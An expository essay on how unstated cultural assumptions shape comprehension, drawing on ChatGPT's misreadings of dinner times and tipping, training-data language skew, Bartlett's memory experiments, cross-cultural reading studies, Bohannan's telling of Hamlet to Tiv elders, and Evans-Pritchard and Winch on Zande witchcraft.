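# Hidden cultural assumptions and the limits of understanding between people and AI models

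## Background assumptions and how a language model acquires them

A background assumption is something that a reader or speaker takes for granted, and rarely states, to make sense of what someone says. Any account of an event leaves most of it out, and people fill in the rest from what they already expect. Some of these expectations are close to universal. Others, such as when dinner guests should arrive, differ between cultures, and people seldom notice that they hold them. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, also fill gaps in what a user tells them. How they fill those gaps depends on the text and human ratings that developers train them on.

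In early 2024, a researcher at the University of British Columbia described in The Conversation how ChatGPT replied to a story in which guests showed up for dinner at 8:30 p.m. ChatGPT suggested reasons why the guests were late, although the story didn't give the time they were invited for.

The reply went wrong before it offered any reasons. The story doesn't include the time the hosts expected their guests, and the reply makes sense only if that time was well before 8:30. The researcher thinks ChatGPT "likely" assumed 6 p.m., a standard North American dinner time, though this is an inference from its output. On that assumption, the guests arrived two and a half hours late, a detail that isn't in the story and would probably be false for a dinner in Madrid. Such a long delay needs explaining, so ChatGPT gave reasons for it. The error is hard to see afterwards because those may be good reasons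 for being late.

The same article reports a similar exchange from 2023. When told that a couple in a Madrid restaurant had tipped four percent, ChatGPT suggested that they were frugal, on a tight budget or unhappy with the service. It had the facts right but applied the North American standard of tipping 15 to 25 percent, whereas the norm in Spain is not to tip. By early 2024, ChatGPT cited cultural differences when a user asked whether a tip was appropriate. The researcher could not tell whether more training data or a specific fix by OpenAI had made the difference. Both cases are anecdotes about models that OpenAI has since replaced, so they illustrate how such an error works but are not evidence of how often it happens now.

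People make the same mistake. In *Good night at 4 pm?!*, a 2022 interview from UBC Language Sciences, the computer scientist Vered Shwartz recalls an American friend texting her that they could meet in the afternoon to go sightseeing. He meant any time after noon, but she answered "why so late?" because the Hebrew equivalent of "afternoon" usually refers to four or five o'clock.

Shwartz (2022), in *Good Night at 4 pm?!*, asked online workers in the United States, India, Brazil and Italy which hours they would call morning, noon, afternoon, evening and night. Answers for morning hardly varied, but those for afternoon and evening varied more. Shwartz suggests that this is because afternoon and evening depend on customs such as dinner time, while morning and night depend on the sun. Greetings on Twitter also suggest that custom matters. Vilares and Gómez-Rodríguez (2018), in *Grounding the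 Semantics of Part-of-Day Nouns Worldwide using Twitter*, found that in Spain "good morning" remains the usual greeting until 14:00 and "good afternoon" becomes usual only from 14:40.

### Schemas, common ground and cultural frames

A schema is an organised expectation about what a kind of event or object is usually like, which people use to fill in what a text leaves out. In the 1970s the computer scientist Marvin Minsky adapted the idea for machines as a structure with slots, each of which takes a default value when the situation doesn't supply one. A dinner-party schema has slots for the host, the guests, the food and the hour, and the story in the ChatGPT case did not give the hour.

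Defaults do no harm when both parties have the same ones and know it. Such defaults are part of their common ground, which is what the parties to a conversation believe and believe each other to believe. Stalnaker (2002) traces the term to the philosopher Paul Grice. Two people can have the same information without it being common ground. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024), Betty emails Fred that she will be in town tomorrow and sends Barney the same message separately. Both men now know, but neither knows that the other knows. If she had addressed one email to both, her visit would be common ground between them.

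Spelling this out in full leads to an endless series: each believes it, each believes that each believes it, and so on. The psychologist Herbert Clark (2025), in *Common Ground*, rejects the series as a picture of what goes on in anyone's head and prefers a finite definition from the philosopher David Lewis. A proposition *p* is common ground for a group if there is some basis *b* such that

1. each member has the information that *b* holds;
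2. *b* indicates to each member that they all have the information that *b* holds;
3. *b* indicates to each member that *p*.

Two neighbours in Toronto can both presume that dinner guests come at about six, on the basis that both have visibly lived there for years. Clark calls this communal common ground, because it rests on membership of a community, as opposed to personal common ground, which rests on experiences two people have had together. He argues that a chatbot has no biography and belongs to no community beyond "English speakers", so its users are unsure what they may presume. ChatGPT, in turn, had no basis in its dinner reply for presuming a dinner hour in common with the user, and the reply fits only a user who has the same dinner hour as North Americans.

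A cultural frame is a set of background assumptions common among people raised in one culture, though never held by all of them. Clark's imaginary Julia is a Californian, an electrical engineer, a Lutheran and a skier, and she takes different things for granted with each group. Even a simple survey result can combine people from different groups. Among Shwartz's 100 respondents in India, 35 percent gave Tamil as their native language, 24 percent English and only 16 percent Hindi.

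Failing to understand differs from understanding and disagreeing. A parent in Toronto who hears that a family in Madrid eats dinner at nine may think this far too late for the children, but has still followed the story. ChatGPT's reply failed earlier, because it got the events wrong. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker's distinction between accepting a claim and believing it, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, shows why understanding does not require agreement. A person can treat a claim as true for the length of a conversation without believing it.

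The distinction also limits what some well-known tests can show. The Conversation describes two efforts from 2023, one at the University of Copenhagen and one at the AI company Anthropic, that gave language models questionnaires about human values and found their answers close to American ones. Such a result shows whose opinions the answers resemble, but a model could give American opinions and still read a Spanish story correctly.

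### Where assumptions enter a model

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection, most of it from the web. Each poor prediction leads to a small adjustment of the model's internal numbers. If "dinner" appears near "6 p.m." more often than near "9 p.m." in that text, a model that predicts well will come to favour 6 p.m., even without explicit instruction about when people dine.

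Shwartz's study gives a rough idea of how much ordinary text reveals in this way. Her program searched Wikipedia for clock times in the same paragraph as words like "evening", counted how often each hour appeared, and chose start and end times that captured as many of those counts as possible. Checked minute by minute against her respondents' answers, it was right 84 percent of the time for English and 90 percent for Italian, but only 65 percent for Portuguese. The program was not a language model, but it did better in three of the four languages than mBERT, an early language model that Shwartz also tested.

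In Finnish, "night" accounted for 82 percent of the time expressions found, and the program wrongly put the Finnish night at 20 hours. Shwartz attributes this error mostly to the lopsided counts. Writers also tend to leave out what is trivial to them, so they are least likely to state explicitly the assumptions that everyone in their community holds.

Developers choose which text a model is trained on. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a model from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a starting pool of 104 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, from mid-2013 to late 2024. After some cleaning, a classifier estimated how likely each document was to be in English, and the developers kept those that scored at least 0.65. Although this rule filters only by language, it also determines whose pages the model can learn from.

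*Apertus* (September 2025) describes a model built to be multilingual, with training text in 1,811 languages. Its developers set aside about 40 percent of the pretraining text for languages other than English, which leaves roughly 60 percent for English. Earlier shares were higher; Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, cite 89.7 percent for Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023. The makers of the major commercial models publish no such breakdown, as an anthropologist points out in The Jakarta Post. The skew toward English does not simply mirror the web, where W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026) put English at 49.5 percent of sites in August 2026, although that figure counts sites rather than text.

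In the next stage, instruction tuning, people write example answers to typical requests and rate the model's answers. Developers use both to turn the text predictor into an assistant. A rater who eats dinner at six will not notice the cultural assumption in an answer that calls a nine o'clock dinner "late".

Nayeem and Rafiei looked for traces of this skew at both stages. They compiled 1,813 pairs of American and British spellings and vocabulary, and calculated the American form's share of each pair's occurrences. American forms were more common in all six pretraining collections and all 21 datasets for later training. In the later datasets they made up 76 percent of 28.9 million occurrences, and 81 percent in the data used to teach a model which answers people prefer and which are safe. The later training data therefore does nothing to offset the skew in the pretraining data. However, these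 figures measure only linguistic form. Spelling hints at where a text comes from, but many people who use American spelling have different customs, such as eating dinner at ten.

Evaluation is the third way a model acquires background assumptions. Developers score a model's answers to test questions, using human graders or a model judge (a language model that scores other models' answers), and keep the changes that raise the score. If the graders share the assumption in the reply about the late guests, they pass it. Researchers have begun to trace which stage produces a model's cultural default, the frame its answers reflect when the prompt names no culture.

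### Why a language is not a culture

According to an article in The Conversation, adding more languages to the training data may not solve the problem. A French model would represent France better than it represents other French-speaking countries, just as English models underserve the many English speakers outside North America.

*CultureScope* (2025) tested models on Spanish and Chinese culture and found that performance depended on what a model knew about the culture, not only on its command of the language. Longer reasoning did not reliably make up for missing knowledge. *Multilingual != Multicultural* (2025) compared the answers of successive models from Google's Gemma family and from OpenAI with people's answers to the World Values Survey, a questionnaire that researchers run in many countries. As the models got better at Portuguese, their answers moved closer to those of Portuguese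 speakers, but the pattern was inconsistent in other languages. Because this study measures agreement with a population's values, it is only indirect evidence about understanding.

Models also learn from more than one culture's data. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) located the servers behind 175,000 web addresses from C4, a widely used collection of English web text, and found 51.3 percent of them in the United States. India had 3.4 percent as many as the United States, and Nigeria had 0.03 percent as many, or about 27 addresses in the whole sample. These numbers surely undercount Indian and Nigerian writers, since many sites are hosted abroad.

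*AboutMe* (2024) used better evidence: what site owners say about themselves on their "about" pages. The United States and the United Kingdom still lead, but India, China, Germany, Italy and South Africa are all among the ten most frequent countries. English text also describes other people's customs at length, as in tipping guides. It is better described as a mixture of many cultures' assumptions, with American ones appearing most often. A model may therefore have encountered Spanish dinner times often in training and still answer based on North American ones.

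### The argument and its two readings

The worry about hidden assumptions rests on four premises:

1. Comprehension relies on background assumptions.
2. Some of these assumptions differ between cultures, and the people who hold them do not notice them.
3. Language models learn their assumptions from data and feedback in which a few cultures dominate.
4. Evaluators who hold the same assumptions miss the errors that result.

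If all four premises hold, models will systematically misread some people, and the people responsible for catching these errors will tend to miss them. Hardly anyone disputes the first premise. For the third, there is strong evidence about where the text comes from, but much weaker evidence about which assumptions models draw from it. The second and fourth can hold only as tendencies, since the researcher who reported the dinner reply noticed what was wrong with it.

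The conclusion's implications depend on how strongly one reads it. On a strong reading, understanding across cultural frames is impossible in principle, because it requires assumptions that the outsider lacks. On a weak reading, lacking those assumptions leads to systematic errors that can be corrected.

Ordinary conversation supports the weak reading. Clark quotes a real exchange in which Roger asks Nina whether she and her husband have a car. She is unsure of the phrase, so she repeats it and answers only after he confirms it. Clark adds that speakers aim to establish things well enough for their current purposes, never perfectly. This is a problem for the strong reading, because if understanding required a complete match of assumptions, even two neighbours in Toronto would not understand each other. *Challenges and Strategies in Cross-Cultural NLP* (Hershcovich et al., 2022) describes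 two remedies for language technology, supplying the missing background or adapting the content to the audience's setting, but both presuppose that someone can know what is missing.

A defender of the strong reading can reply that repair can fix only the assumptions that someone thinks to question. Shwartz asked "why so late?" because the plan sounded odd to her. If both senses of "afternoon" had produced a sensible plan, neither friend would have asked anything. This is a good reply, but it shows only that some misunderstandings go undetected, not that nobody could ever detect them.

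On the weak reading, an error can be corrected, but in practice only if something signals it. Much of the text that models learn from is one-way writing, whose authors must guess what their readers share with them, as Clark says of newspaper reporters. ChatGPT could have asked what time the hosts had invited their guests. If the errors disappear once someone supplies the missing background, for instance that the dinner was in Madrid and the invitation was for 8:30, the weak reading is right about those errors. Supporting the strong reading would require cases in which the misreading persists even after people have explained everything they can.

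## Readers who rebuilt a foreign story to fit their own culture

A reader who lacks a story's background assumptions and can't ask about them still has to make sense of the story. The Cambridge psychologist Frederic Bartlett studied how people do this. In *Remembering* (1932), he describes giving English readers "The War of the Ghosts", a Native American tale from the Pacific Northwest. Two young men go down to a river to hunt seals, and warriors in a canoe invite them to join a raid. One of them goes. During the fighting he hears the warriors say he has been shot, but he doesn't feel ill, and he decides they must be ghosts. He goes home and tells his people what happened. At sunrise he falls down, something black comes out of his mouth, and he dies.

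The tale doesn't explain why he died or what the black thing was. Bartlett's readers read it twice and wrote it down from memory about 15 minutes later. He had them write it again after days, weeks or months without rereading the original, a method he called repeated reproduction. He also used serial reproduction, in which the next person read the previous person's written version.

The readers dropped much of what they did not recognize, and they replaced or explained much of the rest. Save My Exams, a revision site for school pupils, lists the standard examples. The text shrank from about 350 words to about 180, "paddling" became "rowing", and a spirit wound became a flesh wound. Readers also added "therefore" and "because" where the tale only gives one event after another.

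The change to "rowing" does little damage. The flesh wound changes the plot, because it supplies an ordinary cause of death and leaves the ghosts no role in it. An added "because" introduces the reader's own claim about what caused what, though it may look like a small improvement in style. The site describes the chain method, in which each person retells the previous person's version, so the loss of half the text probably exaggerates what a single reader forgets. *Bartlett revisited* (2014) compared this method directly with repeated recall by one person and found more forgetting and relatively more distortion when material passed from person to person, but it used lists rather than a folk tale.

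Bartlett's results were well known for decades, but according to Bergman and Roediger (1999), in *Can Bartlett's repeated reproduction experiments be replicated?*, nobody had successfully replicated the repeated-reproduction experiments, and several partial attempts had failed. Their own attempt, which included a six-month retest of everyone they could reach, succeeded. Participants forgot the story over time and rationalised what they remembered, and a larger share of their accounts was distorted after longer delays. At long delays they also added new statements.

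Wheeler and Roediger's *Disparate Effects of Repeated Testing* found that the interval between tests was the main reason recall got worse from test to test in Bartlett's work but improved in some other experiments. Bartlett also gave several examples of detailed and accurate recall, as *Misremembering Bartlett* (2002) points out, so the popular summary of his work, that memory always distorts, goes too far.

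Bartlett's experiment has a serious gap as evidence about culture because it had no comparison group of readers who had grown up with tales of this kind. The story may be hard for anyone to remember. And if distortion grows with delay, forgetting must account for some of it. His readers may have fully understood the tale on the first day and rebuilt it only later.

### Letters about two weddings

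In *A cross-cultural perspective on reading comprehension* (1978; journal publication 1979), Steffensen, Jogdeo and Anderson dealt with the missing comparison group by using two groups and two texts. Adults from India and from the United States each read a letter about an Indian wedding and a letter about an American one. After each letter, they did an unrelated task to clear it from short-term memory, then rewrote the letter as closely as they could. The experimenters had divided both letters into idea units, small pieces of content such as the remark that a ring is almost two carats, and they checked each rewritten letter against these.

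Both groups read the letter about their own culture's wedding faster and recalled more of its idea units correctly. They also elaborated more on that letter, adding details that the text did not contain but that fit the culture it described. They distorted the foreign letter more, making serious errors about its content because they knew too little about the event or made it resemble a custom at home.

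Steffensen (1981), in *Register, Cohesion, and Cross-Cultural Reading Comprehension*, looks more closely at how a distortion arises. Two women, one Indian and one American, read the first 302 words of the Indian letter one clause at a time. Both were married and in their early thirties, and both had bachelor's degrees. After each clause, they told an interviewer what they had learned so far and what they expected next.

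The writer of the letter remarks that the groom's parents "did not create any problem in the wedding", even though he is their only son. The Indian woman already knew why this was worth mentioning. A groom's family can make demands, and the parents of an only son can make bigger ones, so parents in that position who ask for little have behaved well. After reading the first clause, she said only that in-laws can cause problems if they want to. She explained the rest after reading that the groom was an only son.

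The American woman had no such schema. At first she couldn't believe that the parents would cause trouble, since the families had arranged the marriage. When she reached the mention of the only son, she drew on a schema she did have, in which well-off parents object to an unsuitable match. She concluded that the groom had "married beneath his station" and joked about a chambermaid, though the letter contains nothing about the bride's rank. She had taken a remark about in-laws who made few demands to mean that they put up with a poor choice of bride.

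Nothing in the sentence would have shown her this. The in-laws seem generous in both readings, and "even though" makes sense in both. She had noticed something odd, but her guess explained it, so she had no reason to keep asking.

An elaboration comes about in the same way. In the main experiment, Indian readers who rewrote this part of the letter connected the only son with the worries of the bride's parents and with the fact that the groom's parents had asked for no dowry. The letter makes neither connection, but Steffensen accepts both as appropriate because they fit how such negotiations go. The Indian readers and the American woman all added links that the text lacked, and only someone who knows the custom can tell which additions are errors. ChatGPT's reasons for the late dinner guests would be an elaboration if the dinner was in Toronto and a distortion if it was in Madrid.

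Having the right schema can make an assumption harder to see. The letter includes the phrase "the marriage was arranged only a month ago", which can mean that the families chose the couple or just that someone organised the event. The American woman saw both meanings at once. The Indian woman talked about how hard it was to organise a ceremony in so little time. The interviewer asked her many questions before asking outright whether this was an arranged marriage, and she replied, "I didn't even think of it any other way."

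Other readers have been just as unaware of a second meaning. *Cultural Schemata and Reading Comprehension* (Reynolds, Taylor and colleagues, 1981) describes a 1977 experiment with two passages that could each be read in two ways. One could be about a prison break or a wrestling match, and the other about an evening of cards or a rehearsal by a woodwind quartet. Men training to teach physical education mostly took the passages to be about wrestling and cards, while women training to teach music mostly took them to be about the prison break and the quartet. Most said that no other reading had occurred to them, though more people noticed one in later repetitions of the experiment.

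Readers may also rebuild whole books in this way. Steffensen argues that American academics read Kingsley Amis's novel *Lucky Jim* as the story of a clumsy young lecturer trying to secure a permanent job, whereas British readers see a conflict between classes. The novel contains clues to class, such as Jim's flat northern accent and his degree from Leicester, but the job story fits the text so well that American readers can make sense of it without them. This is an observation about readers, not an experiment.

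### Unfamiliar words, poor memory or culture

Unfamiliar English cannot fully explain the wedding results. It could explain why Indian readers struggled with the American letter, but not why Americans, reading their own language, distorted the Indian one. The Indian letter also cannot simply have been the harder text, because then the Indian readers should have done worse on it too.

Steffensen also checked the six sentences in each letter that join two ideas with a word such as "because" or "since". Anyone could follow the connection in two of them. In the American letter, for example, few of the groom's friends come to the wedding because he is from California and the trip is long. The other four connections depended on knowing the culture. The writer of the American letter is surprised that the men looked so well after a stag party that ended at 3 a.m., but eight Indian readers remembered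 only that there had been a stag party.

Americans recalled more of the connecting words than Indians did in three of the four sentences that depended on culture, but the groups were much closer on the two neutral sentences. If trouble with English grammar had caused the gap, the gap should have appeared in all six. The results for the Indian letter were less clear, partly because two of the sentences were next to each other and readers mixed them up. Steffensen also predicted, wrongly, that foreign readers would often recall both ideas but forget the word that joined them. But some Americans joined ideas from the Indian letter with a "because" that did not belong there. A teacher would probably blame poor English if someone writing in a second language made that mistake.

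Vocabulary is a more plausible explanation in an experiment that Reynolds and colleagues ran in the United States. They gave 186 eighth-grade students a letter in which a boy describes trading insults with other boys in a school lunch queue. The writers intended the scene as "sounding", or "the dozens", a game of ritual insults that the researchers describe as most common among Black adolescents. Black students more often took the scene as verbal play, and white students more often took it as a fight. One white student from a rural school distorted the scene, recalling that the fists were "flying by the dozens". A student who doesn't know "the dozens" as the name of a game lacks both the word and the schema, so their effects are hard to separate here.

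The difference between the groups was also modest. When students rated statements about the scene, all groups found the fight more plausible than the game, though Black students favored the fight only slightly less. Many Black students read the letter the same way most white students did.

Poor memory is the more serious rival explanation. Reynolds and colleagues cite a study in which supporters and opponents of nuclear power read about a fire at a power station. Their opinions had little effect on a test taken right after reading, but a week or two later, people on each side accepted false statements that suited their views. We would expect this if readers understood the text correctly and distorted it later in memory, which could easily have happened during Bartlett's long delays too.

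It does not explain the American woman's misunderstanding about the only son, since she misread the sentence while it was in front of her. In the lunch-queue experiment, White students also reproduced more of the letter's content in their summaries than Black students did, but they more often misunderstood what kind of event it described. A person can remember a text well and still misunderstand it, so a test of recall alone would not have revealed the problem.

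That leaves missing knowledge, and culture is only one source of it. People living in the same country interpreted the wrestling passage differently depending on their sex and what they were studying. This supports the weak reading of the argument about hidden assumptions, that such errors can be corrected, because people can acquire knowledge they lack. In *Schema and deviation effects in remembering repeated unfamiliar stories* (2020), Rubínová, Blank and colleagues gave people four variations on an unfamiliar type of story. That was enough for them to build a new schema, and their immediate recall improved.

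### Hamlet among the Tiv

None of these readers could question the writer. Steffensen notes that speakers can repair a misunderstanding as they talk, while a reader's mistake goes uncorrected. The best-known account of a story told in person to listeners from another culture is *Shakespeare in the Bush* (Bohannan, 1966), in which the anthropologist Laura Bohannan describes telling the plot of *Hamlet* to the elders of a Tiv homestead during her fieldwork in Nigeria. She had told a friend in Oxford that the plot and motives of the great tragedies would be clear everywhere, and she expected to prove it. The elders interrupted constantly and insisted that she explain whatever they didn't understand.

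| Event in the play | What the elders took for granted | How they read it |
|---|---|---|
| The dead king appears and speaks | Nothing of the individual person survives death | A witch sent an omen |
| Gertrude marries Claudius about a month after the funeral | A younger brother marries the widow and becomes father to her children | Claudius did well |
| Hamlet behaves as if mad | Only witchcraft, or seeing the beings that live in the forest, makes people mad | Someone bewitched Hamlet |
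| Hamlet shouts "A rat!" and kills Polonius behind a curtain | A hunter shouts before he shoots, and any person within range answers | Polonius was a fool to keep quiet |
| Ophelia drowns | Water cannot hurt anyone, and only witches make people drown | Her brother Laertes killed her by witchcraft |

The changes build on one another. The Tiv believe that only relatives in the male line can bewitch a man, and Hamlet's only such relative in Bohannan's version is his uncle Claudius. The elders had been shocked that Hamlet meant to kill his father's brother, who was now his father by marriage, and they thought a wronged son should appeal to his father's age mates instead. But if Claudius had driven Hamlet mad by witchcraft, Claudius had brought the attack on himself. The elders murmured their approval, because they now found the story good again.

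One elder reasoned that Laertes had run up fines and gambling debts in Paris, so he drowned his sister Ophelia to sell her body to the witches. He said Hamlet spoiled the sale by jumping into her grave, so Laertes would try to kill him. The elder asked whether this was what happened next, and Bohannan had to admit that it more or less was. He had predicted the duel from an explanation that has nothing to do with Shakespeare's. A correct guess about what comes next is therefore weak evidence that someone has understood the story.

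All of this comes from one anthropologist's anecdote. Nobody else recorded the conversation, and it took place over three pots of beer. The blogger Beach Combing writes in *The Tiv and Hamlet* (2010) that Bohannan also told the story in a BBC radio talk. The printed version is a polished comic story in which she loses the argument. Her audience was a single homestead, and the elders did not always agree. When the old man who led the homestead called Hamlet a fool for not consulting a diviner, another elder objected that a diviner might have been afraid to accuse a chief.

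Language was also a barrier, and the elders made allowances for her because she was still struggling with Tiv. The nearest word she could find for "scholar" also meant "witch", so Horatio sounded like a witch from the start. She had no Tiv word for a ghost and used the English one. The elders also heard her paraphrase, with chiefs, farms and machetes in it, rather than Shakespeare's text. Unfamiliar words may explain a good deal here, though they explain little in the wedding experiment.

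Even so, the case comes closer than the experiments to what the strong reading requires, which is a misreading that persists after people have explained everything they can. Both sides could say where they differed, and often did. Bohannan told the elders that a widow in her country mourns for two years. One of the old man's wives asked who would hoe the widow's farms in the meantime. Later the old man said that they believed her about European marriage customs. On that point, then, they understood the custom but thought it was a bad one.

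The elders, however, objected to each of Bohannan's explanations of the ghost. She told them that a ghost is a dead person who walks and talks, that it is not a corpse animated by witches, and then that it is the dead man's shadow. They replied that dead men can't walk and cast no shadows. The old man finally agreed with her, in the tone people use to humour a child, but soon went back to talking about omens.

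Here Bohannan gave up and let the ghost become an omen from a witch. From then on she told a version of the story that suited her listeners. She had already skipped the soliloquy in which Hamlet expresses his disgust at the marriage, because she could not see how to make it understandable. The elders misread *Hamlet* to the end, but Bohannan had stopped explaining well before then and had left out some passages that might have corrected them, so the case does not show that explanation was bound to fail.

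Bohannan, in turn, quickly learned to reason within the elders' frame. When they mentioned what causes madness, she took out her notebook and asked questions. Within minutes she had worked out from their rules that Claudius must be the culprit, before the old man suggested it himself. She did not need to believe in witchcraft to reason about it. This counts against the idea that people cannot understand a frame they did not grow up in, although she was a trained anthropologist on her second field trip and had good reason to want to learn.

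The elders had no such reason, because they did not think they had anything to learn about witches. "People are the same everywhere; therefore, there are always witches," the old man told her. Bohannan had started from the same belief about human nature and had concluded from it that *Hamlet* could have only one meaning. The elders accepted that marriage customs differ from one country to another, so they took what she told them about widows as information about Europeans. But they regarded witchcraft as a fact about how things happen, so they concluded from what she told them about ghosts only that the elders of her own country had never explained the story to her properly.

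## Witchcraft as a second kind of cause among the Azande

The Tiv elders told Bohannan that water cannot hurt anyone, so a witch must have drowned Ophelia. In their account witchcraft replaces the ordinary cause, but among the Azande of central Africa it has a different role. In *The Notion of Witchcraft explains Unfortunate Events*, a chapter of his 1937 book *Witchcraft, Oracles and Magic among the Azande*, the British anthropologist Evans-Pritchard describes how the Azande explain it when an old granary falls on people.

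A Zande granary is a heavy structure of beams and clay that stands on wooden supports. People sit under it in the heat of the day to talk, play games or work. Termites eat the supports, and sometimes a granary collapses and injures whoever is underneath. Every Zande knows about the termites and knows that people sit there for shade. But the granary might have fallen at any time over several years, and it fell while particular people were sitting under it. Evans-Pritchard and his European readers would call that timing a coincidence and leave it unexplained, whereas the Azande explain it by witchcraft.

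In the Azande account, termites made the granary fall, and the people had their own reason for sitting under it. Witchcraft explains why the two events coincided, not what knocked the granary over. Without witchcraft, they hold, the people would have sat there and the granary would have stayed up, or it would have come down when nobody was under it.

Evans-Pritchard learned this partly by arguing. A boy cut his toe on a tree stump in a path, the cut festered, and the boy blamed witchcraft. Evans-Pritchard told him that he had been careless and that the stump had grown there naturally. The boy agreed about the stump, but said he had been watching for stumps, as every Zande does, and would have seen this one if nobody had bewitched him. He added that most cuts heal quickly, and this one had not. He was using witchcraft to explain why he missed the stump and why the cut festered. An outsider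 who thinks he was explaining what cut his toe will consider him wrong and tell him about the stump, which he already knows was the cause.

The Royal Anthropological Institute's *Philosophy as* (2023), a teaching text, turns the granary example into a fictional scenario. An anthropologist from London suggests that the villagers examine the wreck, and they find that termites have eaten through two supports. To his surprise, they then call a second meeting, because they still want to know why the granary fell on those people at that time. A real visitor could make the same mistake of thinking the inquiry is over when the villagers think it is half done.

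The way Azande talk makes this mistake easy. Someone may tell a visitor only that witchcraft killed a man. If the visitor asks how the man died, the speaker says that he hanged himself from a tree. If the visitor asks why, the speaker says that he was angry with his brothers. The visitor has to ask again to learn what witchcraft has to do with it: if everyone who was angry with his brothers killed himself, there would soon be nobody left, so something else must have affected this man. The speaker already knew about the hanging but left it out because it was not the cause that mattered for what people would do next.

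### When Azande do not blame witchcraft

Azande do not blame witchcraft for everything that goes wrong. If they did, it would be too generous to credit them with asking two questions. They don't think witchcraft makes a person lie, steal or commit adultery. Evans-Pritchard heard it offered as an excuse for an offence only once, by a man who had lied to him, and everybody present laughed at the man. If a pot cracks in firing and someone finds a pebble in the clay, they blame the pebble. When a beginner's stool splits, people blame inexperience. But when bowls split for Kisanga, one of the finest woodcarvers in the kingdom, he blamed his neighbours' witchcraft, because he had chosen the right wood and worked it properly. Witchcraft explains a failure when the usual causes have been ruled out, at least in the eyes of the person who suffers it.

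Azande describe the relation between the two causes with a hunting term. When two men spear an animal, they share the meat, and both count as having killed it. Azande call witchcraft the *umbaga*, or second spear. If an elephant kills a man, they say the elephant is the first spear and witchcraft the second.

Whether the Azande talk about witchcraft or the ordinary cause of a death depends on what they can do about it. If a man murders a fellow tribesman, the penalty is death, and nobody needs to look for a witch because there is already someone to punish. If the killer comes from another tribe, the victim's relatives or prince will look for a witch. When the king has ordered an execution, it is treason to say that witchcraft killed the man. Evans-Pritchard compares this with Europeans, who accept scientific explanations of disease and even of insanity but reject them when judging crime and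 sin.

The Azande also disagree among themselves. When a very old man dies, unrelated people say that he died of old age, but not in front of his family, who blame witchcraft. Evans-Pritchard's account may still be tidier than what he saw. The anthropologist Peter Geschiere, who reread the book decades later, contrasts its orderly "explanatory system" with the uncertainty and disorder that recent studies of witchcraft emphasise. He adds that anthropologists of the time wanted to counter Western prejudice by showing that other cultures were coherent in their own way. The book does record some uncertainty. Azande told Evans-Pritchard that they did not know how witchcraft kills and that an older man might, but the older men knew no more than anyone else.

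### People who hold both explanations at once

Psychologists have since tested the central claim, that one person can hold both kinds of explanation for the same event. In *Bewitchment, Biology, or Both*, Legare and Gelman (2008) studied 366 adults and children (aged 5, 7, 11 and 15) in two Sesotho-speaking communities in South Africa where both Western medicine and traditional healing were available. The researchers gave them short stories about people with AIDS and several possible causes for each infection, some biological and some involving witchcraft. Participants judged each cause separately, so they could accept both witchcraft and a virus instead of having to choose between them.

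Every age group accepted biological causes at high rates. A later review, Legare, Evans and colleagues (2012), in *The Coexistence of Natural and Supernatural Explanations Across Cultures and Development*, gives the share of each group that accepted witchcraft for at least one story:

| Age group | Accepted witchcraft at least once |
|---|---|
| 5 | 47% |
| 7 | 59% |
| 11 | 47% |
| 15 | 34% |
| Adults | 100% |

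If people turned to witchcraft only because they did not know how infection works, adults should have accepted it least. The review links the fall among older children to AIDS education in school and the rise among adults to the years since they left school. Adults counted toward the 100 percent figure if they accepted witchcraft for a single story, and the researchers had suggested it to them, so the figure does not mean that adults usually blame witchcraft.

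In another study, adolescents and adults explained the infection in their own words. Some stories mentioned biological risks, some mentioned behaviour that people believe attracts witchcraft, such as jealousy or a lack of generosity, and others mentioned both or neither. Participants mostly gave biological explanations when a story mentioned neither, but mostly gave witchcraft explanations when it drew attention to jealousy or meanness. The same people can therefore look scientific or superstitious depending on which details an interviewer includes.

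The two causes did not always fit together as they do in the granary case. Some participants (38 percent) joined them in a similar way at least once, for example by saying that a witch can put an infected person in your path. Others (57 percent) named both witchcraft and unprotected sex without saying how they were connected, and 26 percent said that witchcraft can cause a disease that only looks like AIDS. This last answer competes with the medical one, since both are about what is making the patient ill. A health worker who had learned from the Azande that witchcraft and medicine explain different things would misunderstand participants who gave this answer.

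Beliefs about an illness can also differ between groups and periods. *Traditional health practitioners' management of HIV/AIDS in rural South Africa*, a study conducted when antiretroviral drugs were widely available, found that the healers interviewed described HIV as a physical illness requiring medical treatment. They did not attribute it to ancestors or bewitchment, though they recognised other illnesses as traditional.

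The commentary *The Coexistence Problem* (2011) criticizes research of this kind for largely leaving out the social causes and consequences of an explanation. That omission is serious if Evans-Pritchard is right that Azande mention witchcraft when it gives them someone to confront, because people answering a questionnaire about a fictional patient have nobody to confront.

People elsewhere also commonly hold two explanations that seem to conflict. Legare and colleagues cite a 2007 Gallup poll in which 24 percent of the American public agreed both that humans evolved from earlier forms of life and that they were created in their present form within the past 10,000 years. Singh (2021) found some form of belief in harm by witchcraft or similar means in 59 of 60 societies sampled from around the world. Europeans historically held similar beliefs, and the Zande explanation seems strange to modern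 Europeans partly because they have given those beliefs up.

### Winch and his critics

Evans-Pritchard opens his chapter by saying that witches, as the Azande conceive them, clearly cannot exist. The philosopher Peter Winch objected to this approach in his 1964 essay "Understanding a Primitive Society". He asked how Europeans could make sense of Zande institutions if the Azande had different standards of what makes sense. *Evans-Pritchard's mistake* (2014), a close reading of the essay, argues that Winch was not simply criticising Evans-Pritchard for disagreeing with the Azande.

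Winch objected to the standard of comparison. The sociologist Steven Lukes explains Winch's reasoning in *Synopsis of Winch*. What counts as real depends on how people use the relevant language, so we learn what "God is real" means by looking at religious talk. The Azande do not use talk of witchcraft as a theory to gain a quasi-scientific understanding of the world, so a European who judges it as a failed theory has misunderstood what it is for.

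Azande hold that a witch inherits the power from the parent of the same sex and that an autopsy can reveal it. They do not conclude that one autopsy settles whether all the men in a male line are witches, although this seems to follow and would soon make almost everyone a witch or almost nobody. Evans-Pritchard saw an unresolved contradiction, but Winch blamed the European for pressing Zande thought where it would not naturally go.

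Winch suggested that Zande magic expresses an attitude to misfortune. People recognise that accidents can upset their lives, and the rites help them deal with the resentment that follows and carry on living together. Europeans have no category quite like this, so they need to extend their own. Winch thought outsiders could understand Zande thought, because birth, death and sexual relations give every society some of the same things to make sense of. He also held that beliefs must be checkable against something independent, so a society's acceptance of a belief is not enough to make it true.

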